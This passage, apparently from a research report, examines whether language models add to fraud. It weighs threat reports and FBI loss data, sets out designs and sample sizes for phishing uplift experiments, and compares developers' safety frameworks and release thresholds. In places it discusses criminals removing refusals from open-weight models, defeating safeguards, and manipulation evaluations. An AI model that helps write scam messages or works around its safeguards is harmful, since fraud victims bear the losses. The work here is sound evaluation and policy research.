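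### What AI companies can see

The developer of a commercial model can examine what its users asked for, instead of guessing from an email's style whether a model wrote it. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help with writing romance-scam messages. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for a fake-job scam in several languages.

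These reports are the most direct evidence that named models have helped with real fraud. However, the developer usually can't see what happens to a message after the user copies it into another app, so it may never learn whether the victim replied or paid. Also, 10,000 users of a bot could include many people who tried it only once.

Developers also see only their own customers, so a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers will not appear in any developer's threat report. Readers cannot tell from the number of cases in these reports whether fraud is increasing, because that number depends on how many investigators a company employs and which cases it publishes.

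### Why prevalence is not uplift

All this evidence concerns prevalence, meaning how much fraud involves a model. Uplift depends on what would have happened without the model. If a spammer who has sent badly written emails for ten years starts correcting them with ChatGPT, every email becomes AI-assisted, but most would have been sent anyway.

Suppose criminals without language models send 100,000 emails a month and find 100 victims. The table shows four hypothetical ways models could change this.

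| What changes | Emails sent | Share written by models | Victims | Extra victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models rewrite half the emails, which work no better | 100,000 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| Models rewrite half the emails, which work 1.5 times as well | 100,000 | 50% | 125 | 25 |
| Models write another 100,000 emails, which work equally well | 200,000 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Models write another 5,000 tailored emails, which work ten times as well | 105,000 | 5% | 150 | 50 |

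A study of who wrote the emails would find the same AI share in the first three cases, although the number of extra victims ranges from none to 100. In the last case, models write only 5% of the emails but add more victims than in either of the first two. So the higher AI share in spam doesn't mean that models have added more to spam than to BEC.

Even in the first case, the criminals may save labour, but an intercepted email doesn't reveal how long it took to write.

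Hao and colleagues found that attackers mainly use language models to polish and vary their text, which suggests that much of the spam falls between the first two cases. This fits the mixed results of the experiments on generic phishing, but it is less reassuring about attackers who couldn't have written a plausible English email without a model.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls for baselines from before and after the release of popular generative AI systems. Losses from business email compromise (BEC) provide one, since the FBI recorded them for years before ChatGPT was released.

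### Did BEC losses grow faster after ChatGPT?

The table combines the 2025 report with figures from the FBI's earlier annual reports.

| Year | BEC losses | Change from previous year | All reported losses | BEC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.87 billion | – | $4.2 billion | 44% |
| 2021 | $2.40 billion | +28% | $6.9 billion | 35% |
| 2022 | $2.74 billion | +14% | $10.3 billion | 27% |
| 2023 | $2.95 billion | +7% | $12.5 billion | 24% |
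| 2024 | $2.77 billion | −6% | $16.6 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $3.05 billion | +10% | $20.9 billion | 15% |

Losses from business email compromise (BEC) grew by 47% from 2020 to 2022 but by only 11% from 2022 to 2025, which is close to the rate of inflation. Growth slowed just as fluent chatbots became available, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that they would cause a surge in BEC.

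The slowdown doesn't prove that models added nothing, because BEC losses might have fallen without them. Over the same period, companies may have introduced stricter payment checks, banks may have stopped more transfers, and some criminals may have moved to investment fraud, where reported losses rose by 89% between 2023 and 2025.

A modest effect would also not show up in these figures. Suppose models wrote 14% of BEC emails and those emails were 25% more likely to succeed. Total successes would rise by 3.5%, but losses often change by two or three times that much from year to year. The figures do make it unlikely that models doubled or tripled BEC losses, unless something else was reducing them just as fast.

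BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025, after two flat years, while the average loss fell from about $129,000 to $123,000. If language models make scam messages easier to produce, they should lead to roughly this pattern of more attempts on smaller targets. But this is only one year of data, and companies may have become more likely to report small losses.

Other kinds of impersonation grew much faster. Losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, and romance and confidence fraud rose by 38%. Models could save the most labour in romance fraud, but the FBI's figures can't show how much of either increase came from models rather than from more scam compounds, more workers or more victims coming forward. Few of these complaints mention AI, but as with BEC, the victims may not have known it was used.

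Disrupting criminal services can also change the amount of fraud for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents phishing tools to criminals. By June, phishing linked to it had fallen to 1.2 million messages a month, from an average of 15.1 million in late 2025. Microsoft found that no single service had replaced it at a similar scale. Its customers could presumably still use language models, but that didn't restore their operations.

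Counts of attempts can swing even more. Microsoft detected nearly 9 million BEC emails in April 2026 and 3.4 million in May, and attributed the April peak to a few very large campaigns. The August campaign sent about as many emails in three days as all BEC senders usually send in eight or nine. If a model wrote the campaign's emails, that one sender could noticeably raise the AI share of BEC for the month.

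### How to read a 1,265% increase

In October 2023, the security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% rise in phishing emails and linked it to ChatGPT. The claim spread widely. *Send to which account?* (2025), an academic paper on using language models to waste scammers' time, cites a news article about it and a CNBC report that attributed a "mammoth increase" in phishing to AI tools such as ChatGPT.

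A rise of 1,265% means the company counted almost 14 times as many emails as before. To interpret that, a reader needs to know how many it counted at the start, since going from 100 to 1,365 gives the same percentage as going from a million to 13.65 million. A security company's count can also grow because it gains customers or gets better at detecting phishing. A starting period with unusually few phishing emails would also exaggerate the rise.

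The FBI's separate count of phishing and spoofing complaints doesn't show a fourteenfold increase. It received about 300,000 in 2022, 299,000 in 2023 and 192,000 in 2025. Complaints don't measure the number of emails sent, and filters may have stopped most of the extra messages, but an increase that large in phishing that reached people should have led to some rise in complaints. The industry count that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite also fell in spring 2023.

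Finally, the percentage doesn't show whether people or language models wrote the emails. The size of the increase alone doesn't establish a link to ChatGPT, because a criminal could send 14 times as many emails with just a template and a bulk mailing service. Hao and colleagues did examine the text, and they estimated that language models wrote about half of spam even in April 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

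## What would a reliable uplift study look like?

Unlike records of real fraud, an experiment can show what the same people would have achieved without a model, because the researchers decide who gets one. Czybik and colleagues list ten studies of phishing with language models, and theirs is the only one that tested personalised emails on a large group and compared both generic and personalised emails with human-written ones. It measured only clicks and tested no novices, so a better study could start from the same comparison and fill those gaps.

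### Separating the writer from the tailoring

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors. For phishing, researchers would combine two types of writer with two levels of personalisation, which gives four groups of recipients.

| | Generic email | Tailored email |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | A | B |
| Model | C | D |

If A and B are the click rates for a person's generic and tailored emails, and C and D are the rates for a model's, then tailoring adds B − A for the person and D − C for the model. The model's uplift over the human writer is C − A for generic emails and D − B for tailored ones. Researchers can also calculate (D − C) − (B − A), which shows whether the model uses personal information better than a person does.

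These subtractions work only if nothing else differs between the groups. The researchers should look everyone up first, remove the people they find nothing about, and then assign the rest to groups at random. All four kinds of email should use the same topics and the same invented senders, so that one group doesn't get conference invitations while another gets password alerts.

Each writer also needs the same information and the same time. In Francia and colleagues' text-message pilot, GPT-4 and the human writers worked from the same details, which the targets had supplied, according to the preprint *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024). Equal time is harder to arrange, because a model finishes in seconds. Researchers could let the model write several drafts and choose among them within the human's time limit. They should also record how long each writer took,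 since saved labour may be the main gain.

A study needs several human writers, because the result from only one may reflect that person's talent. Recipients of the same writer's emails tend to respond alike, so each extra recipient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of recipients per writer and ρ is the share of the variation in clicking that comes from differences between writers. With 50 recipients per writer and a ρ of 0.01, the study needs about 1.5 times as many people. The same problem arises when a model writes one generic email for thousands of people, so researchers should test several emails.

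Researchers should also publish their analysis plan before sending anything, so that it is settled in advance which comparison gives the main result. The German university experiment has produced three multipliers for personalisation: 2.74 in the paper, 2.4 in a summary by BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, and about 1.8 when the comparison covers only people with public information about them.

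### Novices with and without a model

The four groups show how a model compares with a competent writer, but not how much it helps someone who would otherwise write a bad email. To measure that, researchers could recruit novices and randomly give half a model and web search, and the other half only web search. Some novices should know little of the recipients' language, since they may benefit most. The researchers would check the finished messages and send them from their own server, so no novice contacts a target.

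The closest thing to such a trial for fraud is a small laboratory study, *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025), in which 30 novices did phishing tasks, half with GPT-4o mini and half with ordinary internet resources. Mishra and Varshney report that the model improved task completion by 400% and cut the time taken by 57%. If a 400% improvement means five times the completion rate, at most three of the 15 people without the model can have finished. The study measured only completion and speed, so it can't show whether the novices' messages would have fooled more people.

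Researchers in cybersecurity and biology have run larger trials, and fraud studies would probably run into the same difficulties. In 2024 Wan and colleagues had 62 Meta employees attempt one hacking challenge without a model and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B. With the model, non-experts completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone had the model second, so practice on the first challenge could have helped them, and some ran short of time. Randomly assigning participants to separate groups would have avoided both problems.

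*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used separate groups. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, model access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model, so the results for those attacks provided little evidence about uplift. A fraud trial would have the same problem if it measured only completed payments.

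A study can detect more uplift if it measures partial progress as well as completion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks used in making viruses. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. But when the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group got through 21 of them. In fraud, the equivalent steps might be finding a suitable target, writing a usable message and answering the first reply.

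The laboratory result also contrasts with tests done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, yet on many of the tests they did worse than the models did alone. Much fraud happens on a computer, so it may be closer to these tests than to laboratory work. If so, a fraud study would need a group in which the model works alone, because novices may make the model's emails worse.

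People in the control group can also cheat by using AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI.

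One advantage of fraud trials is that the recipients who decide the outcome don't have to know who wrote the message, even though novices always know whether they have a model.

### How many people does it take?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two click rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate sample is:

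**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

For rates of 4% and 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0036, or about 280. Smaller effects require much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

| What the study has to show | People per group |
|---|---|
| A click rate of 10% is higher than one of 4% | 280 |
| A click rate of 6% is higher than one of 4% | 1,860 |
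| Tailoring adds 10 points for a human writer but only 6 for a model, starting from 4% | 1,410 |
| Two rates near 54% are within ten points of each other | 430 |
| Two rates near 10% are within two points of each other | 3,850 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size from 280 to about 475.

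All these figures depend on guessing the click rates correctly. Hong and colleagues had a large enough sample for the completion rates they expected, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. But they saw only nine completions in total, which left them a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Phishing researchers could easily make the same mistake, since a study needs about 80 people per group to detect a rise in clicks from 20% to 40%, but about 550 if the true rates are 4% and 8%. A small pilot in the same organisation would give a better guess than the click rates of volunteers elsewhere.

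The last two rows of the table concern equality, which needs a different kind of test. If a study finds no significant difference, the two emails may work equally well, or the study may have been too small to tell them apart. With 25 people per group, roughly as many as in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, researchers would miss a real gap between 54% and 34% about seven times in ten. To show that a model matches an expert, they have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The figure of 430 holds if the true rates are identical and a gap of ten points is unimportant. That margin would be far too wide for emails with click rates near 10%, because 10% and 19% would count as equivalent.

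The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a small trial. Twenty novices planned a biological task with either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The report acknowledges that the result was not significant and that one outlier affected it, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Because no group worked without a model, the trial could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much uplift either provided.

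Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial gain, but it makes a fivefold increase unlikely. A fraud study that found no significant difference could be useful in the same way if it reported the largest uplift consistent with its data.

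### Outcomes beyond the click

A click is easy to count, but it does the recipient little harm. The outcomes below are closer to a real loss or show how quickly defenders would notice an attack.

| Outcome | What it adds | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entering details on a test page | Distinguishes trust from curiosity | The page should record that someone typed a password, but never store it |
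| Replying | Shows whether the attacker would get a conversation | Replies may contain private information, and each answer prolongs the deception |
| Approving a mock payment | Comes closest to the loss itself | Nobody can be allowed to lose money or get into trouble at work |
| Reporting the message | Shows how soon defenders would know | An employer might use the results to rank staff |

Later outcomes, such as payments, are rarer than clicks, so measuring them requires larger samples. If half of the people who click also enter a password, a study designed to distinguish click rates of 4% and 10% would have to distinguish password-entry rates of 2% and 5%, which requires about 590 people per group. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the middle rate that Heiding and colleagues assume, the study would need about 13,000 people per group. Researchers will therefore seldom be able to measure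 payments by sending emails to the public. They could instead hire people to work for a day in a mock accounts department with invented money, and include a few fraudulent invoices among the genuine ones. Participants might be more careless with invented money than with their employer's, but that should affect their responses to both human and model messages.

Most of these tests require some deception, because people who know that a message is fake can't be fooled by it. Researchers can ask for consent to a vaguely described study, as Heiding and colleagues did when they invited volunteers to receive marketing emails. They can also get permission from the participants' organisation. Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of a university's phishing training, in coordination with its data protection office, security team and administration. An employer's permission is weaker than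 personal consent, so relying on it is easier to justify when sending employees a harmless link than when pretending to be their friend for a week.

*Engineered Persuasion* avoided deception by telling participants the messages were simulated. Participants rated how convincing each message was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The messages came in four levels of workplace detail, each adding to the one before. This design is safe enough to repeat often, but people may be more cautious in a survey than at work. Researchers could use it to choose which messages to test in a field experiment.

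After any deception, the researchers should explain it to everyone, including people who ignored the message, and let them withdraw their data. The employer should receive only totals. If a study imitates a real manager's writing, that manager has to agree to it as well.

The hardest problem is whether to include vulnerable people. Lonely or recently bereaved people may be more susceptible to a romance scam, but they are also the most likely to be hurt when they learn that a friendly chat partner was a model. It is right to exclude them from a study that involves long conversations, but the results may then understate how well the scam works on the people criminals most want to find.

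### With and without safeguards

A fraud study should test each model twice, once with its normal safeguards and once without them. The first test shows what help an ordinary customer could get. The second estimates what help a criminal could get by defeating the safeguards, or by downloading an open-weight model and removing its refusals.

If a study tests only the normal version of a model, a poor result is ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the ability to help or may have refused. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The results therefore reflect both the models' hacking ability and the participants' persistence. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards are less likely to explain the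 low completion rates in their study.

The difference between the two versions also measures the effect of the safeguards. For fraud, this effect may be large for openly criminal plans but tiny for a polite payment reminder, because any model will write one.

### Why the evidence is always old

Heiding and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 and posted their results that December. They released a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, in February 2026. By December 2026 it was still among the best evidence on automated spear-phishing, although developers had released several generations of stronger models.

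The delay can change the conclusion. Aguirre and colleagues finished their hacking trial in January 2026 and published it in late May, reporting that uplift was mostly insignificant. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) described a retest that gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out tasks by itself. The retest used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. No novices took part, but the researchers used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. The human trial was therefore already a poor guide to current risk when it was published.

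Models can change during a study. Participants in Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as the models came out, towards the end of the trial. Fixing the version makes a result easier to interpret but means it will describe an older model. Repeating the study is expensive because, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

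### A practical sequence

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that developers combine cheap automated tests with human studies of the most important scenarios. For fraud, that could work as follows.

For every release, the developer would run model-only tests with and without safeguards. The tests would include requests for help like those Mai and colleagues used, conversations with a simulated target, and a measurement of the cost per finished message or conversation. The developer would also run the previous model through the same tests, so that differences in score could not come from changes to the tests.

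A large jump in any score would trigger a small study with consenting people, which might take weeks rather than a year. About once a year, an independent group would run the full factorial experiment and the novice trial. Each round should include at least three models of different strength, because the main purpose is to calibrate the test that uses simulated targets. If the models that do best on that test also get the most replies from people, the test is useful for ranking the next model. If they don't, the developer should replace the test.

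Each round should also reuse some of the human-written and model-written emails from the previous round. At Hoxhunt, the click rate for human-written emails almost halved between 2023 and 2025. Without reused emails, nobody can tell whether the recipients or the attacks have changed.

This sequence still relies on extrapolation. A calibration based on three older models might fail for a much stronger one, particularly if the new model persuades in a way that affects real people and simulated targets differently.

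### Do capability scores need data about criminals?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda would object that even a perfect set of such tests would leave most of the risk unmeasured. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability score identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. It doesn't show whether criminals will adopt the tool, which ones will, or whether the tool makes new attacks possible.

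Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with 100 questions a hacker might ask a chatbot. Three leading models of 2024 answered at least 90% of them and got between 33% and 55% right. The pair still judged the risk only moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques without making attacks much cheaper or larger. They also cite a decade of research on images altered to fool image-recognition software. The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, yet they found a striking lack of cases in which criminals had used its methods to cause harm.

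Fraud data partly supports their argument. Models have written fluent phishing emails since 2023, but reported BEC losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it, so a forecast based only on models' writing ability would have been badly wrong.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgement about adoption has held up less well. In early 2025 they considered criminals' use of models for phishing to be low, but Hao and colleagues later estimated that models were writing at least half of spam by that April. Data on adoption can therefore be even more out of date than human experiments. This strengthens a counterargument that Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss, that broad capability tests are valuable as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will use. They reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. In fraud, that would mean putting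 less effort into testing whether a model can write one convincing email and more into testing whether it can cheaply hold a thousand conversations.

Adoption data can't replace experiments either, because widespread use may add few victims. The two kinds of evidence fit together in a simple sum:

**extra victims = existing attacks that switch to a model × change in success rate + new attacks × their success rate**

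Suppose criminals switch a million emails to a model, and the share that ends in a payment rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. That adds 200 victims. If cheaper writing also leads them to send another 500,000 emails with a 0.12% success rate, that adds 600 more. An experiment could measure the change in the success rate, and crime records could suggest how many attacks now use a model, but neither directly shows how many attacks would never have happened without one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures to capability tests. For fraud, these may be the best way to estimate that number, because they show which attacks have become worth attempting.

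## Should fraud uplift affect whether and how a model is released?

However well a developer measures uplift, it needs a rule for acting on the results. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must take stronger precautions. These frameworks typically cover biological weapons and hacking. Few cover fraud, although several cover manipulation, which overlaps with it.

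| Framework or code | Version | Fraud | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | No threshold | Dropped in this version |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | As applied in September 2026 | None reported | Two tiers, tested on influence campaigns |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | No separate threshold | One level |
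| Meta | February 2025 | Threshold for large-scale scams | No threshold |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Not named | Signatories must assess it |

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to have a release threshold that results from a test like MakeMePay could have triggered. The beta version of its framework, introduced in late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Fortune (2025) reports that the company said at the time it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. GPT-4.5 was rated medium for persuasion in February 2025, so a rating one level higher would have blocked its release under this policy.

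Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be included.

Fraud is a plausible and measurable harm, but it would probably not meet OpenAI's other criteria. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is below that dollar threshold, and a model could be responsible for only part of it. Fraud is also very old, so the risk would count as novel only if a model made a new kind of fraud possible.

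OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave (the Model Spec), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The political limits don't cover romance scams. The investigations might catch scammers, but they start after a model is released, so they can't delay the release. Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework, with some welcoming its clearer risk categories.

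### Manipulation thresholds and what they measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do.

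Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers what regulators require of the company, does include manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships by itself, exploit trust, and change a target's beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

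That last part would also describe romance-baiting. But the two scenarios in Anthropic's test are political. The goal is to depress turnout for a candidate in one and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. A model could be excellent at befriending one lonely person and poor at running a network of fake accounts, or the reverse.

In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the Tier 2 range. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models), and it released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was right to be cautious about simulated targets, since changing the model that plays the victim can change a scammer's success rate twentyfold. But if a threshold concerns effects on real people and the company tests only on simulated ones, no score can show conclusively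 that a model has crossed it, so the uncertainty always favours release.

Google DeepMind took a more promising approach to that problem in September 2025, when it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Persuading thousands of people to empty their savings accounts could plausibly fit, though the definition doesn't explicitly include fraud.

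The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold exploratory and described a study with human participants. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no AI, one talked to a model that wasn't explicitly told to steer them, and one talked to a model that was. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and observed what participants did. The group without AI provides a baseline that most tests of scam conversations lack.

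Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, along with hacking and weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which dates this version to 17 April 2026, considers it an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closest to setting a real fraud threshold. Its list of catastrophic outcomes included widespread economic damage from long-form scams carried out at scale. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an outcome, and would not release one that gave significant uplift towards it without enabling it. "Uniquely" is a demanding standard, because scam compounds already cause widespread damage with human workers.

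The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Meta declined to sign it. The code describes harmful manipulation as targeting large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. A scam that reaches a million people one at a time might qualify, but the drafters seem to have had elections and public debate in mind.

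California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, includes one type of fraud in its definition of catastrophic risk: theft by false pretences that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. The theft only counts if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and fraud almost never does that much harm in one incident.

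### Has fraud delayed or limited a release?

Anthropic's recent releases show that a company will restrict a model over misuse, but the restrictions concern crimes other than fraud. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, and Mowshowitz notes that its safeguards are looser, mainly in those two fields. There is no equivalent restriction for impersonating someone in messages to strangers.

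The results for manipulation haven't led to limits either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5 did. It also reports that a version with reduced safety training ran a simulated campaign better than Opus 5, though slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The reason, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), was that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei did not attribute the pause to fraud. The misuses he names in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are cyberattacks and biological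 weapons, and Johnson's article mentions hacking. Fable's extra safeguards also cover biology and hacking, so these are much more likely reasons for the pause than fraud. Better classifiers might still catch some scams as a side effect.

### Reasons not to hold a model back

The frameworks mostly exclude fraud because its harm comes in many separate losses. Banks, police and email companies have time to notice a wave of scams and adapt, and banks can sometimes recover the money, whereas a biological attack could kill thousands before anyone responded. If a developer has one team to test for dangerous abilities, it makes sense for that team to focus on the dangers that leave no time to adapt.

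Fraud is also unusually hard to separate from honest work. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious are dangerous whoever asks for them, but thousands of honest companies write "please use our new bank details for this invoice" every week. Whether that request is fraudulent depends on who owns the account. A developer could not remove a model's ability to write it without making the model bad at business correspondence.

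A third objection, known as the marginal-risk argument, is that criminals already have something nearly as good. Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, about open-weight models. In their six-step method, the evaluator first identifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open models, and assesses the existing defences. The evaluator then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could deal with it, and lists the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of added risk for spear-phishing.

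Their paper also gives weight to the benefits of open models, such as letting outsiders study them and spreading control over the technology beyond a few companies. A developer that withholds a model over concerns about fraud gives up these benefits, and protects nobody if a gang can do the same work with another model.

Anthropic has accepted a related argument about catastrophic risks. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to keep its own risks acceptably low whatever competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The same could happen with fraud, and sooner, because scammers can switch to whichever model refuses least.

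### Models as scam detectors

The last objection is that new models also help defenders by spotting scams that older software misses. In 2023, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues asked four language models to identify the intention behind emails. The models did well, and were sometimes more accurate than people but often slightly less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in late 2024, but from only 20 phishing emails.

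A detector that missed one phishing email in eight would still catch 20 out of 20 about 7% of the time. False alarms matter just as much, as they do for chat filters. Ten false alarms per fraud would be tolerable if each alarm led to a phone call to the supplier, but not if it led to the email being deleted.

Detectors can find few signs of fraud in a slow romance scam or a two-line payment request from a hacked account. For the payment request, checking whether the bank account matches the supplier's name would probably help more than a better email detector.

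The marginal test also applies to defence. If an older model already recognises nearly all phishing emails, a newer one can add little protection. The main obstacle to better protection may be that companies haven't installed the detectors they could already buy. If a developer dismisses a model's uplift because criminals have alternatives, it can't count all of the model's help to defenders as a benefit of release.

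### What the marginal-risk argument leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues claimed that evidence is missing, which others can easily misstate as a claim that the risk is small. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools, so a developer that finds no evidence of added risk may not have looked for it. The six steps require more than asserting that "it's already out there".

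Their phishing example is also of limited use for the frauds that now seem most worth testing. They examined a study of emails. Filters, browsers and security software can intercept a phishing email at several points, but a romance scam may contain no link or attachment until the victim already trusts the sender. If models mainly reduce the labour of conversation, evidence about emails from 2023 can't show that the marginal risk is low.

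The "boiling frog" problem that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe is harder to fix. A developer could have a rule against releasing any model that gives fraudsters more than 30% uplift over the best available tool. Four models in a row, each 25% better than the last, would all pass.

Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show the accumulated increase. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a team could do something that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" could mean. If a fraud rule allowed at most a doubling from the 2023 level, the first three models would pass, with a combined increase of 95%, and the fourth would not.

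The fixed baseline measures the total well, but it is a poor guide to what one developer should do. Blocking the fourth model would prevent only the last 25%, while the companies behind the other three would face no restriction. Developers could reasonably report both numbers, using the total to justify industry-wide measures and the marginal figure to judge a single release.

The argument that fraud losses are small also looks weaker when they are added up. If a model raised the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by 5%, Americans would lose another $1 billion a year. That is about California's threshold for a catastrophe, but the losses would be spread over tens of thousands of victims, and a risk report would not include any of them.

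Victims bear the losses from fraud, not the developer, which earns the same fee from a scammer's messages as from anyone else's until it closes the account. A company that weighs a release by its own costs and revenue will therefore accept more fraud than the public would. This is a good argument for making somebody other than the victim pay, but it doesn't follow that withholding the model is the best remedy.

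### Why open weights are different

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways open models differ from hosted ones, which run on the developer's computers. More people can get open models, users can modify them more freely and run them on their own machines, nobody can withdraw them, and developers can hardly monitor them. Each of these differences is useful to gangs as well as to honest users who want privacy or control.

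Customisation matters for impersonation, since fine-tuning on private messages let a small Llama model fool people who knew the sender. A hosted service might also offer fine-tuning, but it could inspect the training data, and somebody else's entire message history should look suspicious.

Being able to withdraw a model matters because tests are often wrong. People find new uses for a model for years after its release, and may build better software around it, as Gressel and colleagues did to make Claude text like a person. A developer that underestimated the fraud uplift of a hosted model can add filters the following week. Before releasing an open-weight model, which can't be withdrawn, the developer has to allow for every later improvement, including the removal of its refusals, so the relevant test is the one without safeguards.

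### Measures short of withholding the model

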